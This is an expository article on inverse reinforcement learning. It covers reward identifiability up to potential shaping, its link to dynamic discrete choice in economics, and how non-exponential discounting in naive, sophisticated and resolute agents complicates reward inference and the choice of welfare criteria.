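# Using prior information and auxiliary data to identify rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, including for agents that do not discount exponentially

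## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and why behaviour leaves them undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. IRL starts instead with a record of behaviour, such as how a taxi driver gets around a city, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

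Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem with two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. They also named the difficulty that has occupied the field ever since, degeneracy, which means that the observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions. A constant reward is a trivial example, because if every step earns the same reward, then everything the agent could do is optimal.

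Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. They estimate people's preferences to predict behaviour under policies nobody has tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, gives the example of car taxes in Denmark. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and at a nearly constant rate, so its history holds little evidence about the effects of a tax cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same buyers would do under other taxes. Degeneracy concerned economists too, because the accuracy of such forecasts depends on the estimated preferences.

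### The decision problem

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward function R(s, a, s') and transition probabilities τ(s' | s, a). The probability of the next state s' depends only on the present state and action. Discounting is exponential, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

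Most of what follows uses one small example. A student has a free evening and can either watch a film or work. Watching the film gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode. Working gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state called Prepared, where the student can either sit an exam, for a reward of 10, or skip it and go to the beach, for a reward of 8. Both of these choices end the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

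A policy π(a | s) is the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted total of reward along one course of events:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The Q-function is the expected return from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')]

Here S' is the random next state, and V(s) is the value of state s, which is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy takes there. Q* and V* are Q and V for the best possible policy. For the student, V*(Prepared) is 10, so Q* is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for working and 8 for the film.

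### From reward to behaviour

To infer rewards from behaviour, an analyst needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed map from reward functions to policies. The simplest model assumes an optimal agent, who always takes an action with the highest Q*. The optimal student always works and then always sits the exam. An analyst learns little about the rewards from this behaviour, because it would be the same if the film were worth 8.9 or −50.

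Real people are not so consistent, and a popular model of their inconsistency is the Boltzmann-rational agent, who takes better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(ηQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(ηQ*(s, b))

The inverse temperature η sets how strongly the agent favours the better action. (Machine-learning papers usually write it as β, which economists use for discounting.) At η = 0 the agent picks at random, and as η grows its choices approach those of the optimal agent. With η = 1 the student works on 73% of evenings and, once prepared, sits the exam 88% of the time.

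Oddly enough, noise helps the analyst. Take the ratio of two action probabilities and the denominators cancel:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = η[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)]

The frequencies of a noisy agent's choices measure how much better one action is than another, whereas an optimal agent's choices give only the ranking. Measuring the size of the difference requires knowing η, because doubling every reward and halving η gives the same policy.

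The Boltzmann agent has a peculiar kind of foresight. Q* is the value of an action on the assumption that every later choice will be perfect, yet the agent will go on making noisy choices tomorrow. The entropy-regularised model removes the mismatch. Its agent maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, namely 1/η times the entropy of its policy, −Σ π log π, at each step. The choice formula has the same shape, but a "soft" Q-function replaces Q*:

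Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + (γ/η) log Σ_b exp(ηQ_soft(S', b))]

The log-sum-exp term replaces the maximum, so having more options raises a state's value. For the student, the soft value of Prepared is log(e¹⁰ + e⁸), about 10.13, compared with a hard value of 10. This raises the probability of working from 73% to 75%. The difference between the soft and hard values is small here, but it is larger in states with many good actions.

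An economist would explain the same formula differently. The student always does what is best, but each option also carries a private shock (a headache, a friend's invitation) that the analyst never sees. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two explanations are equivalent if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail) with mean zero and unit scale, and the entropy bonus has weight 1. The same reward and discount factor then yield the same Q-function, policy and distribution of observed behaviour, so no record of states and actions could distinguish an agent who likes randomness from one who responds to private shocks. Dynamic discrete choice and entropy-regularised IRL are equivalent in this sense, which allows results from one to be used in the other.

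### Changes to the reward that leave no trace

With unlimited data, the analyst can learn the agent's policy exactly, at least in the states the agent can reach, by counting how often it takes each action in each state. More data cannot resolve the uncertainty that remains about the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes this uncertainty by treating a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to the data it would produce. The data determine a reward function R up to a set of transformations T when f(R₁) = f(R₂) if and only if some transformation in T turns R₁ into R₂. Transformations in T therefore leave the data unchanged, while any other change to the reward function would alter the data. If T contains more than the identity transformation, the reward function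 is only partially identifiable.

The most important invisible change is potential shaping. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where the story has ended, and set

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Each transition adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to its reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that adding rewards of this form does not change what the agent should finally learn to do. The paper's purpose was to speed up training by giving the agent extra hints, not to infer rewards from behaviour.

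The proof takes a few lines. Add up the extra terms along any course of events:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The amount added to the return when the agent enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves, and the leftover term shrinks to zero as γ^t does. Every return from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The new Q*(s, a) equals the old one minus Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. In the Boltzmann formula, the factor exp(−ηΦ(s)) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The entropy bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward, so the entropy-regularised agent's policy is also unchanged. This argument requires the discount weight to shrink by the same factor γ at every step, so agents that do not discount exponentially need separate treatment.

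Now give the student's Prepared state a potential of 10 and leave the other potentials at zero.

| Step | R | Q* under R | R' | Q* under R' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening: film | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Evening: work | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Prepared: sit exam | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepared: skip exam | 8 | 8 | −2 | −2 |

The gaps between actions are the same in both Q* columns (1 in the evening, 2 when prepared), so the choice probabilities are also the same, 73% and 88%. But under R the student cares about the exam and gets nothing from working, whereas under R' the student loves working and gets nothing from the exam.

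### How far the ambiguity goes

One could hope that shaping is just one of many invisible changes, or fear it. For noisy agents it is essentially the only one. Write r(s, a) for the expected reward of an action, averaged over next states, and suppose r₁ and r₂ produce the same Boltzmann policy with the same γ, η and transition probabilities. By the log-ratio formula, the two Q-functions have equal gaps between actions in every state, so they differ by some function of the state alone: Q₂*(s, a) = Q₁*(s, a) − Φ(s). The state values then differ by Φ as well. Rearranging the definition of Q* gives r = Q* − γE[V*(S')], and substituting yields

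r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s)

which is potential shaping again. The same argument works for the soft Q-function.

When the reward depends on the next state, there is a further ambiguity. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the analyst can add 1 to the reward for reaching one and subtract 1 from the reward for reaching the other without changing the action's expected reward. Skalse and colleagues call this S'-redistribution. They prove that Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised policies each determine R up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. If rewards depend only on the state and action, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left.

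Counting unknowns gives the same answer. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that with n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n degrees of freedom, one potential per state. The paper also shows that, for any value function, exactly one reward function produces both that value function and the observed entropy-regularised policy.

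One such choice sets the value of every state to zero. With η = 1, the matching reward is the logarithm of the observed probabilities. For the entropy-regularised student, this is about −0.28 for working, −1.40 for the film, −0.13 for sitting the exam and −2.13 for skipping it. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator, and it fits the behaviour perfectly. Since every future state is worth zero, γ only multiplies zero, and the fit is equally perfect for a student who plans years ahead and for one who considers only the present step. Behaviour in a single environment therefore determines neither the reward nor the discount factor, unless the analyst assumes something about one of them.

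Econometricians knew that behaviour leaves rewards undetermined well before machine-learning researchers did. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, credit Rust with showing in 1994 that these models are generically unidentified, and Manski with the point about discounting. They showed exactly what must be assumed to identify the utilities. Once the discount factor, the distribution of the private shocks, and the agent's present and future utility from one reference action are fixed, only one set of utilities for the other actions fits the data. Fixing them at different values gives a different set that fits equally well. They proved this for two periods and noted that it extends to any finite number. Cao and colleagues published the entropy-regularised version in 2021 and acknowledge the earlier result.

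For a perfectly optimal agent, the ambiguity is much wider than shaping. The optimal student's behaviour fits any reward that makes working the best choice in the evening and the exam the best choice afterwards, so it gives only an inequality on the rewards, whereas the noisy student's behaviour gave an equation. This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell, who also proved that any change other than shaping and positive rescaling can spoil the optimal policy. Their theorem is for a designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities and wants a guarantee that holds for all of them. An observer of one agent sees its behaviour in only one environment, and so can rule out far fewer rewards.

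### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity often does not matter. If the goal is to imitate the student, R and R' lead to identical behaviour, and an analyst could even copy the observed frequencies without inferring a reward. Planning is also safe if the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. A use of the reward tolerates the ambiguity if all the rewards that fit the data give the same output for that use. Computing an optimal policy for the environment in which the noisy agent acted passes this test.

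Some hypothetical questions also have the same answer under R and R'. If the student is offered 2 for working, the payment adds the same amount to both rewards, so they remain shaped versions of each other and predict the same response. In *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues study a monopolist deciding whether to enter a market and farmers deciding how to use land. In both cases, they find that the ambiguity changes some predictions but not others.

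R and R' predict different behaviour if the student becomes less patient and γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Under R, working is now worth 5 and the film 8, so the student picks the film 95% of the time. Under R', working is still worth 9, so the student works as often as before. The shaping term was built with the old discount factor, so it no longer cancels when the agent uses a different one.

A reward learned in one environment can give wrong predictions in a new one, even though potential shaping in its original form remains valid there. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) note in *Calculus on MDPs* that this form, which includes a term for the state the agent actually enters, preserves the optimal policies under arbitrary transition dynamics. Suppose the university cancels the exam, so that working now leads straight to the end of the story. The shaping formula correctly assigns this new transition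 a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. But an analyst who learned a reward for "working in the evening" will still use 9, which is an average over next states in the old environment, and will predict that the student keeps working. Letting the reward depend on the next state does not fix this, because the data never contained the new transition and any reward for it would have fitted.

Skalse and colleagues prove a strong, general version of this. For any two environments, and any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose consequences differ between them, some reward function fits all the behaviour in the old environment and gives exactly those expected rewards in the new one. The result depends on allowing rewards to vary with the next state. If rewards depend only on states and actions, the only freedom left is the choice of one potential per state, which was still enough to give the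 wrong answer in the cancelled exam example.

R and R' rank all the student's possible futures from a given evening in the same order, but they disagree about which state is better for the student to be in. Suppose a tutor could put the student directly into the Prepared state. Under R, the student's value would rise from 9 to 10. Under R', it would fall from 9 to 0, because the tutor would have taken away the only part the student enjoys. The student's choices only show how the student ranks futures that start from the same state, so they cannot settle whether the tutor should step in.

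Choosing among rewards that explain the observed behaviour equally well requires a prior or auxiliary data. A prior is a probability distribution over reward functions (and over discounting, where that is unknown) that the analyst holds before seeing the behaviour. Bayes' rule multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the observed choices under that reward. Two rewards that imply the same policy give the observed choices the same probability, so their relative odds stay at their prior values however much of this behaviour the analyst collects. Auxiliary data are evidence beyond the original demonstrations, such as the same agent's behaviour in another task, comparisons between outcomes, stated beliefs, or the agent's choices about whether to restrict its own future options. Such data can change those odds if the two rewards imply different probabilities for the new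 evidence. However, Skalse and colleagues find that, within one fixed environment, most of the usual data sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity.

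## Discounting that is not exponential, and what acting well then means

The proof that potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged assumes that the discount weight shrinks by the same factor at every step. Psychologists and economists have long suspected that people's weights do not shrink this way. An agent whose weights shrink unevenly can abandon a plan without learning anything new. This complicates inference, because an action may be the first step of a plan that the agent will never finish. It also makes it unclear which policy is best, even to someone who knows the reward exactly, a problem that did not arise in the example of the student with the exam.

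### Discount functions and preference reversals

A discount function d(t) is the weight an agent gives now to reward that arrives t steps later, with d(0) = 1. The main forms are:

- exponential: d(t) = γ^t
- hyperbolic: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience
- quasi-hyperbolic: weight 1 now, and βδ^t for every later step t

Hyperbolic weights with k = 1 are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so they fall by half over the first step but by only a quarter over the third. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is exponential except in the first step, where an extra factor β below 1 lowers the weight of everything that is not immediate. Economists call this present bias.

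Uneven weights can produce a preference reversal. In a standard example from *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the time comes they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2 per day produces this reversal. A month ahead, the $110 is worth about 15.3 (110/7.2) and the $100 about 14.3 (100/7). On the day itself, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 about 92 (110/1.2). An exponential agent values the later sum at 1.1γ times the earlier one whether the choice is a month away or immediate, so it never switches.

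Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals, provided the weight depends only on delay. In discrete time, an agent choosing between a reward x that is t steps away and a reward y one step further off is indifferent when x/y = d(t+1)/d(t). One step later, it is indifferent when x/y = d(t)/d(t−1). If these two ratios differ, the agent changes its mind about any pair of rewards whose ratio x/y lies between them. An agent that never changes its mind must therefore have the same ratio γ at every step, so d(t) = γ^t. Conversely, an exponential agent never changes its mind, because the passage of time multiplies all its weights by the same number, which doesn't alter its ranking of rewards.

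The proviso about delay matters because a weight that depends only on the date causes no inconsistency. Strotz imagines looking forward to champagne on 26 September. If he gives the date a high weight because it is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches. If the weight depends on how far off the day is, it can grow. Lattimore and Hutter extend the theorem to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent is consistent exactly when, at every age, its weights on the remaining dates are its original weights all multiplied by the same factor. An agent that cares equally about everything up to a fixed date, and about nothing afterwards, meets this condition.

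One kind of hyperbolic discounter also keeps to its plans. Suppose a promised reward has a constant risk of disappearing, but the agent does not know how large the risk is. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that averaging over a gamma-distributed belief about the risk gives a hyperbolic curve. As time passes and the reward survives, the agent concludes that the risk is probably low and becomes more patient. In their model, the weight at time t on a reward at time τ is S(τ)/S(t), where S is the original curve. Dividing every weight by S(t) leaves their ratios unchanged, so the agent keeps to its plans. An agent that instead restarts the curve each day can reverse its plans. An analyst cannot tell these two agents apart from a hyperbolic pattern in choices made on a single day.

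### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the problem with an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1. The agent can then exercise, for −16, and at the next step enjoy the benefits, for 30. It can also go home at the start or after buying, for 0. The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1 + t). At the start, the possible courses of events are worth:

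- buy, exercise, enjoy: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1
- buy, then go home: −1
- go home at once: 0

The full plan is best. But once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. The rewards haven't changed, but the weight on the exercise has doubled, from 1/2 to 1, while the weight on the benefits has risen only from 1/3 to 1/2.

The agent's behavior depends on how it deals with its own change of mind. A resolute agent keeps the weights it had at the start. A naive agent makes the plan that is best from its current position, takes the first step, and then plans again without noticing that it may abandon the new plan too. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and picks the best action given that prediction.

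| Agent | Value of buying, at the start | Value of exercising, once bought | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | −8 + 10 = 2 | Buys and exercises |
| Naive | 1 | −1 | Buys, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | −1 | −1 | Goes home without buying |

Skalse and Abate prove that resolute, naive and sophisticated agents are all optimal when discounting is exponential. They also point out that a resolute agent may need to keep track of time, because the right action in a state can depend on when the agent gets there. Naive and sophisticated agents can choose their actions based on the state alone.

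Skalse and Abate make each agent noisy by putting its values into the Boltzmann formula. With η = 1, the noisy naive agent buys a membership 73% of the time and the noisy sophisticated agent 27% of the time. Once they have bought it, both exercise 27% of the time. The sophisticated agent here allows for its future preferences but not for the noise in its future choices.

Strotz had already described most of this scheme. He called people who never notice the problem spendthrifts, and he described two remedies for people who do. They can commit themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Strotz committed himself by taking his nine-month salary in twelve instalments, though he admitted he could have used the interest he gave up. Commitment lets an agent that is not resolute achieve the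 same result as one that is, but with some loss. Strotz thought people did not commit themselves more often because tastes and opportunities are uncertain, which makes it worth keeping options open.

Lattimore and Hutter describe a prize that grows while the agent waits. It is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At each step, the agent cares equally about that step and the next, and not at all about anything later. A naive agent, which doesn't notice that its preferences will change, always plans to collect the prize at the next step, so it waits forever and gets nothing.

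A sophisticated agent does collect the prize, but the theory does not determine when. If it expects to collect at the next step, it waits. If it expects to wait at the next step, it collects now. Both patterns are self-confirming, with values of 2/3 and 1/2 respectively. An analyst could therefore know the reward, the discount function and that the agent is sophisticated, and still not know what it will do. In environments that always end, only ties between actions cause this ambiguity. Skalse and Abate resolve it by assuming that the agent chooses among equally good actions with equal probability, which gives exactly one policy.

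An agent can fall between full naivety and full sophistication. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, a partially naive agent has present bias β but believes that its future present bias will be β̂, somewhere between β and 1. Take the gym rewards with δ = 1 and β = 0.5. At the start, the plan to buy the membership and exercise is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 6. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1. The agent expects to exercise if −16 + 30β̂ is positive, so if β̂ is above about 0.53. With β̂ = 0.6, it anticipates most of its present bias, yet it buys the membership and then goes home, as a fully naive agent would. This behaviour therefore doesn't show whether an agent has considerable self-knowledge or none.

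### The evidence that people discount this way

In an experiment with thirsty subjects, described in Columbia University's lecture slides *Time Preferences*, 60% chose juice now over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30% chose the smaller amount.

Present bias is much weaker for money than for things people consume. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimate β for money at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For non-monetary rewards they estimate 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and find no sign of selective reporting. The average non-monetary reward therefore loses a quarter of its value by not being immediate. Present bias for effort falls between that for money and that for consumption. With δ = 1, an agent with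 β = 0.75 would still exercise in the gym example, because −16 + 0.75 × 30 is positive.

Experiments may understate present bias. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days ahead or just before the work. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. Many experiments carry out only one of each participant's choices, picked at random, so if this result holds up, their estimates of β are too high.

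Other researchers doubt that the hyperbolic pattern reflects preferences at all. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked 500 people to value delayed payments and also "atemporal mirrors" of them. The mirror of $50 in 12 months is $50 shrunk 12 times by 4%, paid immediately. Impatience is therefore irrelevant, and any answer that departs from exponential shrinking loses money. People still gave hyperbolic answers. The annual discount rate implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of real delay and by 4.8 points, or 86% as much, for each extra "year" of shrinking. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the mirror choices gave a β of 0.85.

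The delayed payments in that comparison were hypothetical, but Enke and colleagues found a similar link between hyperbolic choices and signs of error when they paid people in food-delivery vouchers. In a further experiment with delayed payments, people who were sure of their answers and gave the same ones when asked again showed about a tenth as much of the hyperbolic pattern as everyone else. This is strong evidence against inferring a discount function from the shape of people's valuations of money. It does not undermine the result from the thirsty subjects, because the study also finds that complexity does not distort estimates from designs that add the same delay to both options, as the juice experiment did.

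Those designs still compare choices about two different delays on one day. To test for a preference reversal directly, researchers ask the same person at two different times, but this has its own problems. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only 20% did when they could choose again at the last minute. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show how time-consistent people could produce the same pattern. Suppose that on the day, a person has an 80% chance of liking the unhealthy snack better by 1 unit and a 20% chance of feeling gorged and liking it less by 5. The unhealthy snack is worse by 0.2 on average, so the sensible plan is the healthy one, but on the day the person will want to switch four times out of five.

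Strack and Taubinsky prove that this is a general problem. For a wide class of preferences, changes of plan rule out time consistency only when people prefer one option in advance and, with probability one, prefer the other later, which hardly ever happens. In their example, an agent plans to do half of a job now and half later, but on average does only 45% of it in the first period. Depending on what the analyst assumes about the cost of effort and about when the agent learns of changes in it, the same data imply a β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, where the higher figure would mean a strong bias towards the future. An analyst can do better if the choices involve something whose value to the person stays the same in the meantime, such as money far in the future. In the version published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky restate this as the result that time inconsistency is identifiable where people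 can price their options.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguished two properties of preferences that a single round of choices cannot separate. Preferences are stationary if delaying both options by the same amount never changes their ranking. They are time invariant if the person applies the same rule on every date. Together, these properties imply time consistency, but a person can have either one without being consistent. Halevy asked students to choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, with the earlier payment either immediate or four weeks away, and then asked again after the four weeks had passed. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, more than half were consistent, and only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students also had stationary preferences, so present bias cannot explain why they changed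 their minds. A repeat with 59 students gave similar results. The choices were about money, where present bias is weakest, so the results do not show what the same students would do about food or exercise.

Present bias over consumption and effort is thus fairly well supported, but apparent hyperbolic discounting of money may largely reflect arithmetic errors. The distinction matters for reward inference because errors should be modelled as noise in behaviour, while preferences belong in the discount function d. Skalse and Abate cite the behavioural evidence for hyperbolic discounting as their motivation, but most of their theorems apply to any discount function, so they do not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

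### Which policy to compute when the agent disagrees with itself

Suppose an assistant knows the gym agent's rewards and discount function exactly, and can lock the gym door from the outside. If the agent discounted exponentially, the assistant would only have to compute the optimal policy. But this agent wants the door locked when it is at the start, and wants it open once it is at the gym.

Strotz thought the usual answer, to give people what they want, has no meaning in such a case. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals," he wrote, and they conflict much as different people do. He compared the situation to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate and one brother dies each year, so control keeps passing to someone with different favourites.

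One answer is to serve the present self, the agent at the moment of choice. The best argument for this is that the agent at the gym has to do the exercise, has all the facts, and has no obvious duty to obey an earlier self that did not have to exercise. Strotz held that it is rational to drop yesterday's plan when it is no longer the best one today. But an assistant that obeys each present self leads to the naive outcome of paying for a membership and not exercising, which the agent at the start ranks below doing nothing. With the growing prize, the agent never collects, although at every step it would prefer collecting at once to never collecting. Letting the present self bind its successors avoids these outcomes but gives the first self enormous power over the later ones, and Strotz asks whether a man should be free to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure.

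The long-run criterion judges a plan by the preferences the agent has when all of the plan's consequences are still in the future. In the quasi-hyperbolic model this means setting β to 1 and keeping δ. With δ = 1 the full gym plan is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, so the door should stay locked. The best argument for this criterion is that the agent's selves mostly agree. When two dates are both in the future, β scales their rewards equally, so every earlier self makes the same trade-off between them. Only the self at the earlier date disagrees. Strotz suggested something similar on practical grounds. He would trust a person's judgement about how much to save and spend for the rest of their life, starting a couple of years from now.

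This treats the wish for something now as a mistake, when it may be a preference like any other. A thirsty person who takes the juice is not obviously making a mistake. For a hyperbolic agent there is also no β to remove, so the analyst has to choose an exponential curve to replace the real one. If the curve matches the first step of 1/(1 + t), γ is 1/2 and the gym plan is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5, so the agent should stay at home. If it matches the later steps, where the weights hardly fall from one step to the next, γ is close to 1 and the plan is worth nearly 13. The plan is worth following only if γ is above about 0.59. Strotz raised this difficulty too, asking why the slope of the curve at the present moment should be the right one to use.

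Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a criterion that does not favour the person's preferences at any one time. Roughly, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, in any of the situations the analyst counts. Where choices conflict, the criterion gives no ranking. Its appeal is that the analyst needs no theory of the true preferences behind the choices. For the gym agent, if the analyst counts choices between binding plans, never buying is better than buying and going home, because the agent at the start would always choose it. Exercising and going home after buying are unranked, since the agent chooses exercising at the start and going home at the gym.

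That gap in the ranking is also the main problem, because the assistant has to do something about the door. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices that rest on a demonstrable error, which can extend the ranking. The mirror experiment provides this kind of evidence, since a person who misvalues an immediate payment has clearly made a mistake. It is much harder to find a mistake in someone who would rather go home than exercise.

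The sophisticated policy does not settle what acting well means either, because it is only the best the agent can do when it cannot bind itself and has no outside help. An assistant that can restrict the agent's later choices has more options, and needs some standard for choosing among them.

Better measurement of rewards and discounting would not supply that standard, because data can fix the inputs to a criterion but not which criterion to use. Each criterion takes a reward function and a discount function and returns a ranking of policies, possibly an incomplete one. Two advisers could agree on every number in the gym example, and agree that the agent is naive, yet one would lock the door and the other would open it. They would predict the same behaviour in every environment, so no observation of the agent's choices could favour either adviser. Asking the agent afterwards whether it is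 glad of the outcome would only add the opinion of one more self. Strotz remarked that some later regret is to be expected from commitments in general, because otherwise there would have been no reason to make them.

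## What behaviour leaves open when discounting is not exponential

To help someone, an assistant has to learn the person's reward and discount functions. For an exponential agent with a known discount factor, noisy choices determine the reward up to potential shaping, which is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate work out the corresponding result for agents that discount in other ways. The reward still has one free number per state, but rewards that fit the choices equally well now produce different policies in cases where the analyst has good reason to compute them.

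### A Q-function for each kind of agent

Write V_n(s; π) for the expected total reward from following policy π from state s, using the weights d(n), d(n+1), d(n+2) and so on. With n = 0 this is how the agent values the state once it is there, and with n = 1 it is how the agent values the state from one step earlier. The naive agent's Q-function is

Q_N(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + max_π V₁(S'; π)]

The maximum is there because a naive agent assumes it will follow whichever plan looks best today. The sophisticated agent's Q-function replaces that plan with π_S, the policy the agent predicts it will follow:

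Q_S(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + V₁(S'; π_S)]

Ties between actions matter for π_S because they can make a sophisticated agent's Q-values jump when its rewards barely change, which cannot happen to a naive agent's Q-values. Suppose a hyperbolic agent with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) can take 1 now or 2 a step later. Both are worth 1 to it now, but one step earlier they were worth 1/2 and 2/3. Under Skalse and Abate's rule of choosing equally often between tied actions, the value one step earlier is 7/12. A tiny change in either reward would break the tie and move that value to 1/2 or 2/3.

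The resolute agent keeps its original weights, so its Q-function also depends on the number of steps t since the start:

Q_R(s, t, a) = E[d(t)R(s, a, S') + max_π V_{t+1}(S'; π)]

Both the preprint and the published version of the paper omit the factor d(t) on the immediate reward from this definition, which must be a slip. Without the factor, a resolute agent in the gym example that has bought its membership would value exercising at −16 + 30/3 = −6 and go home. With the factor, the value is 2 and the agent exercises, as Skalse and Abate say it does.

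Each Q-function then replaces Q* in the Boltzmann formula. The resolute agent's Q-values all shrink with d(t), so its choices get noisier over time, even if it discounts exponentially. Dividing Q_R by d(t) would prevent this without changing how the agent ranks its actions.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

The Boltzmann formula depends only on the gaps between the Q-values in each state. Two rewards therefore give the same noisy naive policy exactly when, for some potential Φ,

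Q_N(s, a) under R₂ = Q_N(s, a) under R₁ − Φ(s)

in every state and for every action. Skalse and Abate call this relation naive potential shaping, and they define sophisticated potential shaping in the same way with Q_S. Their exact characterisations are that a noisy sophisticated policy determines the reward up to sophisticated potential shaping (Theorem 6), and a noisy naive policy determines it up to naive potential shaping (Theorem 7). Both assume that the analyst knows the transition probabilities, the discount function, the inverse temperature and which kind of agent it is. Both also require an episodic environment, meaning one where every episode ends within some fixed number of steps.

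These two theorems follow almost immediately from the definitions. Theorem 5 is the more substantial result, because it shows that for any reward and any potential there is another reward related to the first in this way. Without that result, the set of equivalent rewards might have been very small.

Skalse and Abate prove it by backward induction. They sort the states by the largest number of steps that could remain. In a state where every action ends the episode, the Q-value is just the reward, so they subtract Φ(s) from each reward there. In a state one step further back, the new rewards for everything that can happen later are already in place, so the new value of continuing is a known number. The reward for each action then has to be

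R₂(s, a) = [Q_N(s, a) under R₁] − Φ(s) − E[max_π V₁(S'; π) under R₂]

They repeat this until they reach the start. (The last line of the printed proof adds the expectation instead of subtracting it, but the line it is derived from has the right sign.) The sophisticated case works the same way. Each potential gives exactly one expected reward per action, so with n states there are n free numbers, just as there were for exponential agents.

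The paper does not work out an equivalent reward for the gym, but the calculation is short. Give the state reached by exercising a potential of 30, and every other state a potential of zero. Working backwards:

- Enjoying the benefits now has a reward of 30 − 30 = 0.
- Exercising has to keep its Q-value of −1. Nothing of value follows it any more, so its reward is −1.
- Buying has to keep its Q-value of 1. Seen from the start, exercising is now worth −1/2 and going home is worth 0, so the best plan after buying adds nothing, and the reward for buying is 1.

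| Action | Original reward | Q_N | Alternative reward | Q_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: buy | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start: go home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the gym: exercise | −16 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| At the gym: go home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After exercise: enjoy | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Only the Q-value for enjoying the benefits changes, and the agent has no choice to make there, so the noisy naive agent behaves the same way under either reward. The original reward describes someone who wants to be fit and doesn't follow through, while the alternative describes someone who likes having a gym membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from being fit.

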